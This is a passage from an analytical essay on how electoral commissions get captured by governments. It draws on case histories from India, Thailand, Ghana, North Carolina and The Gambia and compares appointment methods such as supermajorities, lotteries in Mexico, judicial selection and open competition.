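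Better administration may do more for public confidence, but the American evidence is mixed. One study Donovan and Bowler summarise found that people were more confident in counties that ran elections well, and that the gap between winners and losers was smaller there. Another found no link between a state's election performance and confidence in its elections. The Electoral Integrity Project's workshop report *Securing Elections in an Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes early results from a survey experiment by Svitlana Chernykh and Nicholas Biddle. These suggest that voters' confidence also depends on how governments and commissions react to challenges.

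### Using trust surveys to look for capture

Average trust is a poor indicator of whether a ruling party has captured the electoral commission, because a popular party's supporters may not mind. Suppose everyone in a country rates the count at 3 on the four-point scale, and the ruling party, which 55 per cent of voters support, then takes over the commission. If its supporters' ratings rise to 3.5 and everyone else's fall to 2, the national average falls only to about 2.8, but a gap of 1.5 points opens between the two groups.

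Researchers should therefore split the answers by party and follow them over time. But a widening gap doesn't prove that the commission has been captured, because a losing candidate's lies about fraud produce the same gap. Kerr and Lührmann found that citizens of countries with independent commissions agree more with one another about the count, which suggests that disagreement could be a useful warning sign. Part of that pattern is probably arithmetic, since answers can't vary much when nearly everyone answers 4.

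Surveying election officials as well as voters can help. Garnett and James (2020), in *Measuring Electoral Integrity*, point out that voters may pay little attention to how an election is run and may judge it by whether their side won. They compared voters' and experts' views with those of about 1,800 election officials in 31 countries and found the officials' assessments reliable. Officials know about shortages and irregular instructions that voters never hear of. But an official whose commission has been captured by the government risks her job by admitting it, and one appointed for loyalty may see nothing wrong.

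## How commissions are captured: case histories

Case histories can show who took control of an electoral commission and how, while surveys can only suggest that something has gone wrong inside it. These histories trace the laws, appointments and orders a ruling party used to gain control, or to try to. Most of these steps are legal. A government can add seats, choose the members, dismiss those it dislikes or transfer their powers to a friendlier body. A chair, or the officials who run the voter database, can also take control without any change in the law.

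### Adding seats: India in 1989 and 1993

The Election Commission of India had a single member, the chief election commissioner, for almost forty years. The constitution lets the president, who acts on the government's advice, set the number of other commissioners. In October 1989, weeks before a general election, Rajiv Gandhi's Congress government appointed two. Critics saw this as an attempt to constrain the chief commissioner, R. V. S. Peri Sastri, who had been at odds with the government. Congress lost power, and on 1 January 1990 the new government abolished both posts. One of the two commissioners, S. S. Dhanoa, sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the abolition in 1991.

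P. V. Narasimha Rao's Congress government again added two seats to the commission in October 1993. The chief commissioner was now T. N. Seshan, who had postponed polls over malpractice and, that summer, had suspended all elections until the government recognised his powers. A new law gave the three members equal votes and let the majority decide. Seshan challenged the law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1995.

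Both governments acted while in dispute with the sitting chief commissioner, so they probably wanted colleagues who could restrain or outvote him. But a single commissioner whom nobody can overrule is also a danger, and the three-member body went on to run elections that Rao's own party lost in 1996. A reform made for selfish reasons can still be useful. In 2026 the holders of the two added seats objected to the chair's conduct.

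### Choosing the members: India's 2023 Act and Thailand's junta

The Indian constitution expects Parliament to pass a law on how commissioners are chosen, but for more than seventy years Parliament did not, and governments made the choice alone. In March 2023, in a case called *Anoop Baranwal*, five Supreme Court judges filled the gap. They ordered that the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should recommend commissioners until Parliament legislated, according to Onmanorama's *How independent is the Election Commission of India?*

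Parliament passed an Act the same year that replaced the chief justice on the selection committee with a cabinet minister nominated by the prime minister, which gives the government two of the three votes. *Dr. Jaya Thakur vs Union Of India on 23 September, 2026* (Datta, 2026), a Supreme Court judge's opinion on the Act, reproduces other clauses that leave the opposition's member with little power. The law minister and two senior civil servants draw up a list of five names, but the committee may choose someone who is not on it. A vacancy on the committee does not invalidate an appointment, so the prime minister and his minister could apparently act with the opposition's seat empty.

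The first appointments came in March 2024, after a retirement and a resignation had left the chief commissioner as the only commissioner just before a general election. The committee chose Gyanesh Kumar and Sukhbir Singh Sandhu, and the opposition's member, Adhir Ranjan Chowdhury, dissented. In February 2025 the committee made Kumar chief commissioner and appointed Vivek Joshi, over the dissent of Rahul Gandhi, the leader of the opposition.

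Several groups asked the Supreme Court to strike the Act down, and two judges heard them between May and July 2026. Attorney General R. Venkataramani argued for the government that the 2023 committee was a stopgap that Parliament was free to replace, according to Business Standard's *SC says free and fair polls need an independent Election Commission*. He also argued that judges should not strike down a law because of hypothetical bias, since only the commissioners' conduct could show whether they lacked independence. "We have to eat the pudding to know if it is bad," he said. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta said it was wrong to assume that the prime minister and his minister would not act in the interest of democracy just because they had a majority. He asked whether the prime minister should also have to consult outsiders when choosing his cabinet, according to The Indian Express' *Supreme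 Court split verdict on CEC appointment law reference plea* (2026).

The comparison with cabinet appointments is weak, because ministers are supposed to be loyal to the prime minister, while commissioners oversee elections in which he competes. The argument for judging a commission by its conduct is better. Across countries, legal rules predict little about how commissions behave, and a two-to-one panel can choose honest people. But a court that waits for proof of misconduct may get it only after an election has gone wrong, and much of the proof will be in the commission's own files.

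On 23 September 2026 the two judges split over whether they could decide the case themselves. Justice S. C. Sharma wanted a bench of at least five judges. Justice Dipankar Datta thought this unnecessary, because *Anoop Baranwal* had already settled that the executive cannot have exclusive control of appointments. In his provisional view, a minister "cannot be expected to defy his own nominator", which makes the opposition leader's seat "largely ornamental". They agreed to send the case to the chief justice to consider forming a larger bench. According to The Indian Express' *Why is the 2023 Election Commissioner appointment law controversial*, they also complained about delay and pointed out that *Anoop Baranwal* took eight years. The government had raised the need for a larger bench only partway through its argument. Since the judges did not rule on the Act, the government can keep using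 it, and commissioners may finish their terms before a court decides whether their appointments were lawful.

After Thailand's 2014 coup, a junta-appointed legislature passed a law ending the terms of all the sitting election commissioners, and in 2018 it approved new ones. In March 2018 the junta's leader, Prayut Chan-o-cha, used his special powers to dismiss Somchai Srisutthiyakorn, an outspoken commissioner who was awaiting a successor.

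The new commission ran the election of March 2019, in which a pro-army party put Prayut forward for prime minister. Before the vote, the commission asked the Constitutional Court to dissolve an opposition party that had nominated the king's sister, and the court agreed. After the vote, the commission took more than six weeks to publish full results, then allocated the party-list seats by a formula it had not publicly settled beforehand. Eleven small parties each won a seat with fewer than the roughly 71,000 votes normally required. Most of them backed Prayut, and an opposition alliance that had claimed a majority in the lower house no longer had one.

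The commission could say it had applied an ambiguous law, which the Constitutional Court upheld. The 250 senators whom the junta had selected mattered more to Prayut's return than the formula did, because they voted on the choice of prime minister. The formula affected whether he could govern with a majority in the lower house. The commission kept its wide formal powers throughout, and, as in Hungary, the government had no need to weaken a body whose members it had chosen.

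### Removing members: Ghana

Ghana's president appoints the seven members of the Electoral Commission, and the law gives its chair the same protection from dismissal as a senior judge. For years the parties' trust in the commission depended at least as much on the Inter-Party Advisory Committee as on these rules. The commission set up the committee in 1994 so that parties could question its plans. The committee cannot bind the commission, so a chair can legally stop listening to it.

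In June 2018 Ghana's president, Nana Akufo-Addo, dismissed the chair of the Electoral Commission, Charlotte Osei, and both of her deputies. His predecessor and rival, John Mahama, had appointed Osei three years earlier. Akufo-Addo followed the constitutional procedure. After people petitioned for the removals, the chief justice set up a committee, which found breaches of the procurement rules and recommended dismissal. The president must carry out such a recommendation. Mahama's party still considered the removals political.

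Under the new chair, Jean Mensa, the commission compiled a new voter register for the 2020 election and refused to accept old voter cards as proof of eligibility to register. Mahama's party complained that the commission now announced its decisions at the advisory committee instead of discussing them, and the party stayed away from some meetings. The Supreme Court let the new register go ahead. Akufo-Addo then won re-election, and Mahama failed to overturn the result in court.

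In December 2024 the commission, still under Mensa, declared that Mahama had beaten the ruling party's candidate. This counts against the claim that Akufo-Addo controlled the commission, although the earlier events look like capture. Mahama won by about 15 points, a margin too large to hide easily, so the declaration does not prove that the commission would have been as honest in a close race.

In late 2025 Mahama, president again, sent the chief justice petitions to remove Mensa and her deputies. The procedure requires him to forward such petitions whether or not he agrees with them. However, if every change of government brings petitions against the chair the other side appointed, chairs will learn to please whoever is likely to win next.

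### Moving the powers: North Carolina

In North Carolina, the governor used to appoint all five members of the State Board of Elections, with no more than three from one party. In practice, the governor's party always had a three-to-two majority. The board was not designed to be independent of parties, so the dispute has been over which politician gets to fill the deciding seat.

The Republican legislature began trying to change the arrangement in December 2016, weeks after the Democrat Roy Cooper won the governorship. Courts blocked several versions, and in 2018 voters rejected a constitutional amendment on the subject by a wide margin. In November 2024 a Republican, Dave Boliek, won the office of state auditor, which Democrats had held, while Democrats kept the governorship. The next month the legislature overrode Cooper's veto and moved the appointments from the governor to the auditor.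 The provisions were part of a bill presented as hurricane relief.

A panel of trial judges found the transfer unconstitutional in April 2025, but the state's Court of Appeals let it take effect a week later. Boliek appointed a board with a Republican majority, which soon replaced the director who ran the state's elections day to day. In the same weeks, a Republican candidate for the state Supreme Court was trying to have thousands of ballots thrown out after losing by 734 votes. The candidate conceded after a federal judge ordered the state to certify his opponent's victory.

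The legislature gave the auditor the power to appoint the board only when it knew that a Republican would hold the office, and no other American state gives its auditor this job. It could have reduced the governor's influence by adding unaffiliated members, but it gave its own party the majority. The law's defenders have a much better case when they say that voters elect the auditor as well as the governor, and that a three-to-two Republican board is no more partisan than a three-to-two Democratic one. Nobody has shown that the new board changed the result of an election. The reassuring findings on American county clerks do not settle the matter, because state boards have other powers, including certification.

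### Control from within: India's voter-roll revision

Since June 2025 the Election Commission of India has been rebuilding the country's voter rolls in a "special intensive revision" that relies on linking voters, or their parents and grandparents, to older rolls. The revision has struck off 130 million names, according to Business Standard's *A question of independence* (2026), an editorial critical of the Commission. Any thorough revision removes people who have died, moved or registered twice, so the total does not show how many deletions were wrong.

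On 23 September 2026, the day the judges split over the appointments law, The Indian Express published *14 times in 10 months, two Election Commissioners objected on record*. Its reporters had seen the documents. They reported that Sandhu and Joshi, two of the three commissioners, had objected in writing at least 14 times in 10 months to steps they said were taken without their knowledge. Section 18 of the 2023 Act requires the Commission to act unanimously as far as possible and otherwise by majority, and the chief commissioner has no veto.

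The table compares their main objections with the Commission's position. Its sources are The Indian Express's reports and Financial Express' *What did the ECI tell the Supreme Court about its SIR decisions*.

| Subject | What the two commissioners recorded | What the Commission has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| Form for new voters | Joshi warned in May 2026 that the form could not change unless the government amended the rules, and Sandhu agreed. A compulsory question about the previous revision's roll appeared online in July. Sandhu called it "unauthorised and illegal". | The question belongs to a separate declaration. The online layout could have looked like an amendment, so on 21 October the Commission decided to display the two separately. |
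| Voter database | Joshi warned in May of "gradual centralisation" and proposed an outside audit. Sandhu wrote in August that state officials lacked full access. | Only a local registration officer's order can change an entry. A committee with outside experts will review the software. |
| Appeals in West Bengal | Sandhu asked in August who had authorised appeals, in the Commission's name, against voters whom judicial officers had kept on the roll. | It told the Supreme Court that 1.61 million such appeals were pending, but not who had filed them. |

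The database gives whoever controls it power over officers who are legally in charge. In Goa, registration officers heard the cases of people the software had flagged because their details did not match a relative's on an older roll, and found 97 of them eligible. The software had no way to record the decision. The state's election office asked headquarters for a fix eight times in a week and got no answer, and the final roll left out the 97. The officers could not use their legal authority to restore them, although nobody had changed the law or given the officers an order. Ninety-seven votes would rarely decide an election.

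The same problem affected far more people in West Bengal. The software flagged about 6 million voters there, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court transferred the decisions on their cases from the Commission to judicial officers. About 2.7 million of these voters lost their place on the roll. Special tribunals have since received 3.8 million appeals and decided about 126,000 in five months. At that pace they would need some twelve years to finish, so the right to appeal is of little use to voters who would miss two general elections before their hearing.

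The Commission denies that it has broken down. It first replied through unnamed officials, who said in Business Today's *'All decisions taken unanimously'* that individual commissioners' opinions are not decisions. IANS's *SIR and the dissent debate* (2026) reports the Commission's position that written objections are normal in a body with several members and that earlier quarrels were worse. In 2009, for example, a chief commissioner recommended removing a colleague, Navin Chawla, for alleged partisanship. The government refused, and Chawla later became chief commissioner.

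The Commission formally answered in an affidavit to the Supreme Court on 26 October, filed jointly on behalf of Kumar, Sandhu and Joshi. It said all three members had approved the orders of June 2025, October 2025 and May 2026 that started the revision, according to Hindustan Times' *All SIR decisions unanimous, Form 6 not amended*. It described the extra declaration as a convenience, since applicants who could link themselves to an old roll would not need to supply documents. It also said that the commissioners' July letters to the cabinet secretary, India's most senior civil servant, concerned one officer and the division of work, and that the disputed order never took effect because Sandhu and Joshi had jointly countermanded it.

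The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggests. The affidavit covers the three orders, while most of the reported objections concern what officials did afterwards in software, on a web page and before the tribunals. All three commissioners could have approved the revision, and two of them could still have learnt from a newspaper how staff were carrying it out. Sandhu says he learnt about the online form that way. The Commission concedes that "certain steps taken by the officers" needed correcting.

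Majority voting protects a commission only on questions that reach a vote. According to the Commission's description in NDTV's *Poll Body's 'Unanimous' Defence In Supreme Court Over SIR Row*, each division's file goes to one commissioner, then the other, then the chief, and all three sign the decision. If an official changes a web form without opening a file, the two commissioners are not asked to sign anything and can object only after they find out, when voters are already using the form. In the dispute over the officer's duties, they found out within a day or two, and their majority prevailed. Joshi proposed an outside check of the database in May, and in August Sandhu recorded that he did not know what had become of it. The full Commission met on 9 September for the first time in four months.

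The law also makes the two objectors easier to remove than the chief commissioner. Removing the chief commissioner takes a process in Parliament like the one for a Supreme Court judge, but the president can remove the others on the chief commissioner's recommendation. There is no sign that Kumar has threatened to recommend their removal. The Chawla case shows that a government can reject such a recommendation, so a commissioner in dispute with the chief commissioner may depend on the government's protection.

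None of this yet amounts to capture in the sense of party control. The objections concern decisions by the chair or headquarters staff, and the complaint about the form is that the Commission acted without the government, which has the legal power to amend it. Opposition parties allege that the revision targets voters who do not support the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). The best available test is West Bengal, where deletions exceeded the winner's margin in 49 of 294 seats. The BJP won 26 of these and its main rival, the Trinamool Congress, won 21. The Indian Express found no evidence that the revision affected the outcome.

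An even split is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks. If most of the wrongly deleted voters would have supported the Trinamool Congress, restoring them would only have enlarged its 21 victories, and the seats in doubt would be the BJP's 26. Even then, the deletions may have changed the result in only a few of those seats. In a hypothetical two-party seat with a margin of 5,000 and 8,000 deletions, more than 81 per cent of the deleted voters would have to choose the loser to reverse the result, even if all of them voted. Settling the question would require sampling deleted voters in each seat and checking who was eligible.

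The Supreme Court has moved cautiously. On 5 October it said that it could not act on a newspaper report alone but would annul any decision that proved unlawful. On 27 October it promised to examine the Commission's records but declined to order the Commission to preserve its files (Hindustan Times, *Supreme Court refrains from directing Election Commission to preserve files*). Gandhi and other opposition leaders then asked to put 48 written questions to the commissioners and senior staff, to be answered under oath. They argue that the Commission has claimed unanimity without giving the dates, file numbers or minutes that would prove it. They also cite a reply under India's freedom of information law that reportedly said no decision to start a nationwide revision had been taken in 2025 (Free Press Journal, *Supreme Court Seeks Election Commission's Response To Rahul Gandhi's 48 Questions*).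 On 17 November the court let the Commission file objections to the questions and set the next hearing for 9 December (Business Standard's *SC to hear on Dec 9 pleas alleging irregularities in SIR* gives the background). A deputy commissioner, not any of the three members, swore both of the Commission's affidavits, so sworn answers from Sandhu and Joshi would be the most informative evidence so far.

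Parliament has been no quicker. In March 2026, 193 opposition members gave notice of motions to remove Kumar, and the presiding officers of both houses rejected them in April. Another 73 members submitted a fresh notice that month, which was still pending in September, according to Outlook India's *Why Is Gyanesh Kumar In The Opposition’s Crosshairs Again After SIR?*

Meanwhile the chief commissioner is about to gain influence over constituency boundaries. On 3 December the upper house voted 177 to 65 for a bill to redraw them (Rai 2026, *Rajya Sabha passes the Delimitation Bill with 177 votes in favour*). The boundary commission would consist of a government-appointed judge, the election commissioner of the state concerned, and the chief election commissioner or a colleague he nominates. Kumar's term runs until January 2029, so he could sit through most of the work. At least half of the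 state legislatures still have to ratify a linked constitutional amendment, according to ANI's *Venugopal Attacks Modi Govt Over Short Winter Session of Parliament* (2026). A seat for the election commission is not unusual, and in 2020 an earlier chief commissioner sent a colleague to redraw the boundaries of Jammu and Kashmir. But the bill lets the chief commissioner alone decide who fills the seat while a court is considering whether he has been making too many decisions alone.

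### The Gambia: a president's own commission declares him beaten

Judging by the other cases, The Gambia's commission should have been ineffective. President Yahya Jammeh, who had taken power in a coup in 1994, appointed its members and had dismissed some of them. According to Birch and Van Ham, the courts partly made up for the commission's weakness.

In December 2016 the chair of the Gambia's electoral commission, Alieu Momar Njai, announced that President Yahya Jammeh had lost to Adama Barrow. Jammeh conceded on television. A few days later the commission corrected an adding error that cut Barrow's lead from about 51,000 votes to about 19,000, and Jammeh withdrew his concession and demanded a new election. Soldiers occupied the commission's offices, and Njai fled abroad. Jammeh petitioned the Supreme Court, but it had too few judges to hear the case because he had left most of its seats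 unfilled. He gave up power in January 2017, after troops from neighbouring countries crossed the border.

Njai's courage mattered, but so did the method of counting. Gambians vote by dropping a marble into a candidate's drum, and in 2016 officials counted the marbles at each polling station in front of the parties' agents. A false national total would have contradicted figures that thousands of people had already seen. Seven opposition parties had also united behind Barrow. The count did not force Jammeh out, because the army supported him for weeks afterward. In terms of Chernykh and Svolik's model, the commission told everyone who had won, and foreign troops then reduced Jammeh's chances of winning a confrontation.

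### Telling capture from an unpopular but lawful decision

People write case histories about commissions that did something dramatic, which limits what the cases can prove. If a historian found that the government chose the members of nine out of ten captured commissions, that wouldn't show that government appointment leads to capture unless the share were lower among honest commissions. Evidence of interference also tends to be best where courts demand documents and newspapers print them, which is why so much is known about North Carolina and India, while a commission in a closed country can be far worse and leave almost no record.

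A single case can still refute a universal claim. The Gambia refutes the claim that a president's appointees will never declare him beaten, and Thailand refutes the claim that strong legal powers make a commission neutral. Sandhu and Joshi are evidence against a cruder version of the appointments argument, because a panel with a government majority chose both. Cases can also show how a step works, such as how software can cancel a registration officer's decision. They can't show how common any of this is, or how much a better rule would have helped.

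Losing parties often call a decision capture when they just dislike it. Rahul Gandhi has described India's commission as already "captured", according to Hindustan Times' *‘EC captured, now Delimitation Commission’*. A more useful test starts with whether the decision-makers knew who would gain. A rule adopted two years before an election may help any party, but Thailand's commission chose its seat formula after the vote, and North Carolina's legislature chose the auditor when it knew his party. Ghana's new register is harder to judge because the commission announced it before the vote and a court reviewed it, but the opposition had no real say in it.

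The next thing to check is whether officials followed the legal procedure, which is the issue in India's dispute. If a law requires three people to decide and one of them, or a member of staff, decides instead, the decision is unlawful even if it favours nobody. But following the procedure does not rule out capture. Akufo-Addo removed Osei by the correct procedure, and Hungary's coalition appointed its commissioners by the required vote.

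The most telling test of a commission is how it treats the ruling side when a decision would hurt that side. Ghana's commission passed in 2024 and The Gambia's in 2016. Thailand's failed in 2019, although one election is a small sample. The test is hard to apply in India because the disputed decisions concern millions of voters whose politics nobody has recorded. The documents so far establish that collective control failed at several points. Whether the failure favoured the BJP depends on who the wrongly deleted voters were and what the Commission's files contain, and the Supreme Court has the power to order an examination of both.

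## Who chooses the commissioners

Governments in Hungary, Thailand and India shaped their commissions mainly by choosing who sat on them, which is usually legal and attracts less attention than cutting a commission's powers. Countries have tried many ways of giving others a say in appointments, which differ in whose consent the government needs. Most fail when the government already controls the person or body that must consent.

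### The president alone, or by agreement with the opposition

Letting the president or prime minister choose the commissioners is quick, and voters know whom to blame for a bad appointment. The method does nothing to make good appointments more likely, though a leader who wants rivals to accept the next result may choose well. In The Gambia, a president's own appointees declared that he had lost the election.

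In Kenya, President Daniel arap Moi at first chose every electoral commissioner himself. Before the 1997 election, government and opposition members of parliament agreed that opposition parties would nominate ten more. In 2002 a commission formed under that agreement announced that Moi's party had lost, and power passed to another party for the first time since independence.

The agreement was not written into law, and before the 2007 election President Mwai Kibaki, who had won in 2002 as the opposition's candidate, replaced most of the commissioners without consulting his rivals. The commission declared him re-elected by about 230,000 votes, the opposition refused to accept the result, and more than 1,100 people died in the violence that followed. The commission's chair, Samuel Kivuitu, soon told reporters that he did not know whether Kibaki had won. An official inquiry led by Johann Kriegler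 concluded that nobody could establish who had won.

The comparison overstates the agreement's benefit, because Moi's party lost by a landslide in 2002 and the 2007 race was close. Even so, in 2007 the opposition had few people inside the commission whom it trusted to say whether the count was honest. Under an agreement of this kind, the largest parties can also divide the seats among themselves and leave newer parties without representation.

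### A two-thirds vote in parliament

Many countries require a supermajority in the legislature, usually two-thirds, to appoint commissioners. They do so because a government rarely holds that many seats, so it has to find candidates whom some of its opponents can accept. In a 300-seat chamber, a two-thirds rule requires 200 votes, so a government with 165 seats must win 35 votes from other parties, while one with 205 seats needs none. The table shows how many votes each government would need from other parties under four possible rules.

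| Rule | Votes needed | Government with 165 seats | Government with 205 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 151 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-fifths | 180 | 15 | 0 |
| Two-thirds | 200 | 35 | 0 |
| Three-quarters | 225 | 60 | 20 |

Raising the threshold protects the opposition after a landslide, but in an ordinary parliament it lets a smaller group block every candidate. A legislature could instead elect the commissioners proportionally, which would give the opposition seats on the commission but not a majority. With seven commissioners to elect, 38 votes would guarantee a seat, so the government's 205 members would elect five and the opposition's 95 would elect two.

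How often a government wins a two-thirds majority depends on the electoral system. According to Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute, Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 53.2 per cent of the votes and 141 of the 199 seats in Hungary's April 2026 election. A two-thirds majority requires 133 seats. If seats had been proportional to votes, Tisza would have won about 106 and needed the support of about 27 members of other parties.

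Viktor Orbán's Fidesz, which lost that election, had held a two-thirds majority in Hungary's parliament for a total of 14 years, according to Topky's *Čaká Maďarsko veľká zmena?* Parliament elects seven members of the National Election Commission for nine years, on the proposal of the country's president, and each party in parliament can send a delegate. With that majority, Fidesz could elect all seven without opposition votes. In the Council of Europe's *Hungary’s parliamentary elections*, international observers found the technical preparations efficient and professional, but judged that the commission's impartiality and independence were affected because the governing parties had elected or appointed most of its members.

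The delegates gave the opposition less influence than they seemed to. ODIHR's *Statement of Preliminary Findings* (2026), from the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, notes that only the commission's president may propose decisions and that a 2022 amendment took away the votes of delegates from parties outside parliament. Tisza, which went on to win the election, had no seats in the outgoing parliament and therefore no vote on the commission.

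Some evidence favours the commission. According to its own report, summarised in 24.hu's *Négy választókerület átrajzolását javasolja az NVI* (2026), it made 404 decisions during the election period, most of them on complaints and appeals, and courts changed 5.2 per cent of them, or about 21. That low rate could reflect sound decisions or deferential judges. The commission also certified a heavy defeat for the people who had chosen it, but Tisza led by almost 15 points, and a close result would have been a harder test.

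Tisza now has the power that Fidesz had. In September 2026 parliament elected five judges to the Constitutional Court, all Tisza nominees, by 137 votes to 6 (ma.hu's *Megválasztották az Alkotmánybíróság új tagjait* lists them). One was the legal director of Transparency International's Hungarian branch and others were senior judges and professors, so a party choosing alone does not always choose badly. The same majority can amend the constitution. According to Topky, Tisza planned an amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whose office proposes the election commissioners. A party with a two-thirds majority can therefore replace the president who nominates the commissioners and also approve the nominees.

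Tisza says it wants a more proportional electoral system, so that no party is likely to win two-thirds again. One party would then be unlikely to choose the commissioners alone, even if the appointment rule stayed the same. Sereg (2026) reports in *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit* that Magyar has promised new rules within one and a half to two years. Until then, his government benefits from the system it criticises and could fill any vacancy on the commission alone.

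### Mexico: an exam, a supermajority and a lottery

Mexico combines three methods to choose the councillors of its National Electoral Institute (INE). An expert committee screens applicants, the Chamber of Deputies votes, and if the vote fails someone draws lots. Infobae's *Presidente de Diputados promete vigilancia al INE para garantizar los comicios* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. A technical committee of five people evaluates the applicants. The Chamber's political board, made up of the party leaders, names three of them, and the national human rights commission names two.
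2. The committee sends the board a shortlist of five for each vacancy.
3. The board tries to agree on a name, which needs the votes of two-thirds of the deputies present.
4. If there is no agreement, the Chamber draws a name from the shortlist by lot. If the Chamber fails to do so, the Supreme Court holds the draw.

The committee used to have seven members, and the country's transparency institute named two of them. The government's majority abolished that institute, so the party leaders' three nominees became a majority of the committee.

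Drawing lots ends a deadlock without rewarding the side that caused it, at least if the shortlist is balanced. If it isn't, whoever wrote the list in effect makes the choice. Suppose a government values a friendly commissioner at +1, a neutral one at 0 and a hostile one at −1. If the list has one friendly, three neutral and one hostile candidate, a draw is worth 0 on average, so a government that dislikes risk may as well agree on a neutral candidate. If the list has four friendly candidates and one neutral one, the draw is worth 0.8 on average, and the government has no reason to accept anyone the opposition would like.

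In 2023 Mexico's governing coalition, led by the party Morena, held fewer than 280 of the 500 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, short of the two-thirds needed to elect commissioners alone. The parties failed to agree, so the Chamber drew lots for all four vacancies, including the presidency, which went to Guadalupe Taddei. The lottery therefore gave the coalition the same chance as anyone else of getting a president it liked, depending on who was on the list of candidates.

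The coalition has been much stronger since the 2024 election, when it won nearly three-quarters of the seats with about 54 per cent of the vote. It now has 365 deputies, more than the 334 needed for two-thirds of a full Chamber. When three councillors' terms ended in April 2026, the coalition could choose their successors alone.

The Chamber approved the selection procedure by 408 votes to 35, with only Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) deputies against, according to Noroeste's *Perfiles afines a la 4T seleccionan lista de aspirantes a consejeros* (2026). The technical committee's membership had less support. Ovaciones' *Diputados designan Comité Técnico para elegir consejeros del INE* reports that the National Action Party (PAN) abstained and the PRI did not sign. Noroeste reports that all three of the party leaders' nominees had ties to the federal government or to bodies linked to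 the ruling party. One, a judge, had been proposed for her court by President Claudia Sheinbaum.

The committee gave 328 applicants a multiple-choice exam on subjects such as electoral law and human rights, and let up to half advance. The exam could remove unqualified applicants but did little to separate the strongest, since two of the top scores were 99 and 98 out of 100. The final fifteen included an interior ministry official who had helped to draft Sheinbaum's electoral reform, according to Noroeste's *Propuestas para designar a nuevos consejeros del INE llegan a la Cámara*. When the PAN and the PRI asked the committee to explain its criteria, Ricardo Monreal, who leads Morena's deputies and chairs the political board, refused to demand an explanation.

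Some bargaining took place, but only inside the coalition. The Green party objected to one candidate, Alejandra Tello, and she dropped out, according to El Horizonte's *Mayoría de Morena define nuevos consejeros del INE* (2026). The coalition has only 31 votes to spare in a full Chamber, so an ally with more than 31 deputies can veto a name. The interior ministry official was also not chosen, because the coalition had agreed on two women and one man. The man it chose, Arturo Chávez, ran the state printing company that holds the contract for voter cards until 2031.

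On 21 April the coalition elected all three by 334 votes to 127. Since the rule counts only deputies present, the coalition needed 308 of the 461 votes cast. Monreal had said the aim was to choose professional and impartial people, "sin filias y sin fobias" (without likes or dislikes), according to Entrelíneas' *Por mayoría, Cámara de Diputados elige a Blanca Cruz García* (2026). The opposition parties replied that all three were close to the government, according to SDPnoticias' *Diputados aprueban terna de consejeros del INE* (2026). The three councillors' votes over the next few years will be better evidence of their impartiality than either claim, since earlier councillors voted much as the parties that sponsored them would have wished.

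A larger vacancy followed when Taddei resigned on 26 October 2026 after allegations about INE contracts and conflicts of interest with suppliers. Nobody has established any wrongdoing by her, according to Récord's *¿Quién sustituirá a Guadalupe Taddei en el INE?* (2026). Her successor will take over during preparations for the 2027 elections and serve until April 2032. Monreal expected the choice to take four or five weeks. By mid-November, Marcelo Torres Cofiño, a PAN deputy, was warning that it could slip into early 2027, according to Figueroa's *Elección de la nueva presidenta del INE podría irse a periodo extraordinario* (2026).

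On 25 November the parties still had no agreement. Arellano (2026) reports in *Atorón para relevo en el INE empuja una definición por mayoría* that the PAN had gone to the electoral tribunal over the delay and that Morena blamed the PAN for causing it. A specialist Arellano interviewed expected either a vote by the coalition or a lottery. The opposition gains little from holding out in either case, because a united coalition can elect its own candidate, and otherwise the lottery will draw from a shortlist written by a committee that the party leaders' nominees dominate.

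### Judges, and shares for each branch of government

Another approach is to have judges, rather than politicians, choose the commissioners, or to appoint judges as commissioners. Costa Rica's Supreme Court elects the members of the electoral tribunal by a two-thirds vote of its judges. The tribunal is among the best-rated election authorities in the world and one of the most trusted in Latin America. Joseph explains that Latin American countries put judicial bodies in charge of elections because presidents had so often undermined the vote.

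Egypt also has a commission of ten judges from various courts, but experts rate its elections very poorly. Serving on a commission doesn't make judges more independent than they already were. Joseph warns that where courts are weak, the arrangement gives a ruling party another reason to corrupt them. Costa Rica's success is therefore better evidence of the quality of its courts than of the method, and a country whose judges people don't trust cannot expect the same result.

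South Korea divides the choice among the branches of government. The president appoints three of the nine members of the National Election Commission, the National Assembly selects three and the chief justice nominates three. No branch can fill a majority of seats, so each would need at least two members chosen by the other branches to form one.

The weak point is that the president appoints the chief justice, with the Assembly's consent, so the shares are not fully separate. A president whose party controls the Assembly can have some influence over all nine seats. This influence is limited because Korean presidents serve one five-year term, and members and chief justices often outlast the president who chose them.

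The method has not protected the commission from attack by a president. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, he sent troops to the commission's offices and later justified this by claiming that its computer systems were open to manipulation. He headed one of the branches that choose the commissioners but still did not accept the commission as neutral. The declaration failed within hours because the Assembly voted it down, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office.

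### Open competition

In an open competition, the posts are advertised like other public jobs, and a panel compares applicants against published criteria. This is meant to widen the field beyond people politicians know and to make a poor choice embarrassing. According to Joseph, the Dutch interior ministry appoints the seven members of the Electoral Council through open recruitment. New Zealand also advertises posts on its Electoral Commission, but parliament makes the formal decision by recommending names to the governor-general.

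Governments in the Netherlands and New Zealand can get the commissioners they want without much difficulty. The Dutch minister makes the appointments, and in New Zealand a simple majority of parliament can carry the recommendation. A habit of neutral public appointments protects both commissions, and in the Netherlands so do coalition governments whose parties watch one another. The good reputation of both countries' elections is therefore weak evidence that their appointment methods work. Mexico's case shows that parties can still make a deal over appointments after a competitive exam.

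Kenya adopted stricter rules for choosing commissioners after the violence that followed its 2007 election. A selection panel of people nominated by parties, lawyers and religious groups interviews applicants and sends the president a shortlist only slightly longer than the number of posts. This leaves the president little choice, so politicians fight over who sits on the panel instead. After the commissioners' terms ended in January 2023, disputes in parliament and the courts over the panel's membership left the commission without members until July 2025. By-elections could not be held during that time, and some constituencies had no representative for more than a year.

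To guard against such a gap, the law can require selection to start well before terms end and specify what happens if it fails. Mexico uses a lottery as the fallback, and another option is to let outgoing members stay until their successors arrive. However, a government that likes the outgoing members would then have reason to delay, so the lottery is better if the shortlist is fair.

### Seats for the parties, and the Côte d'Ivoire ruling

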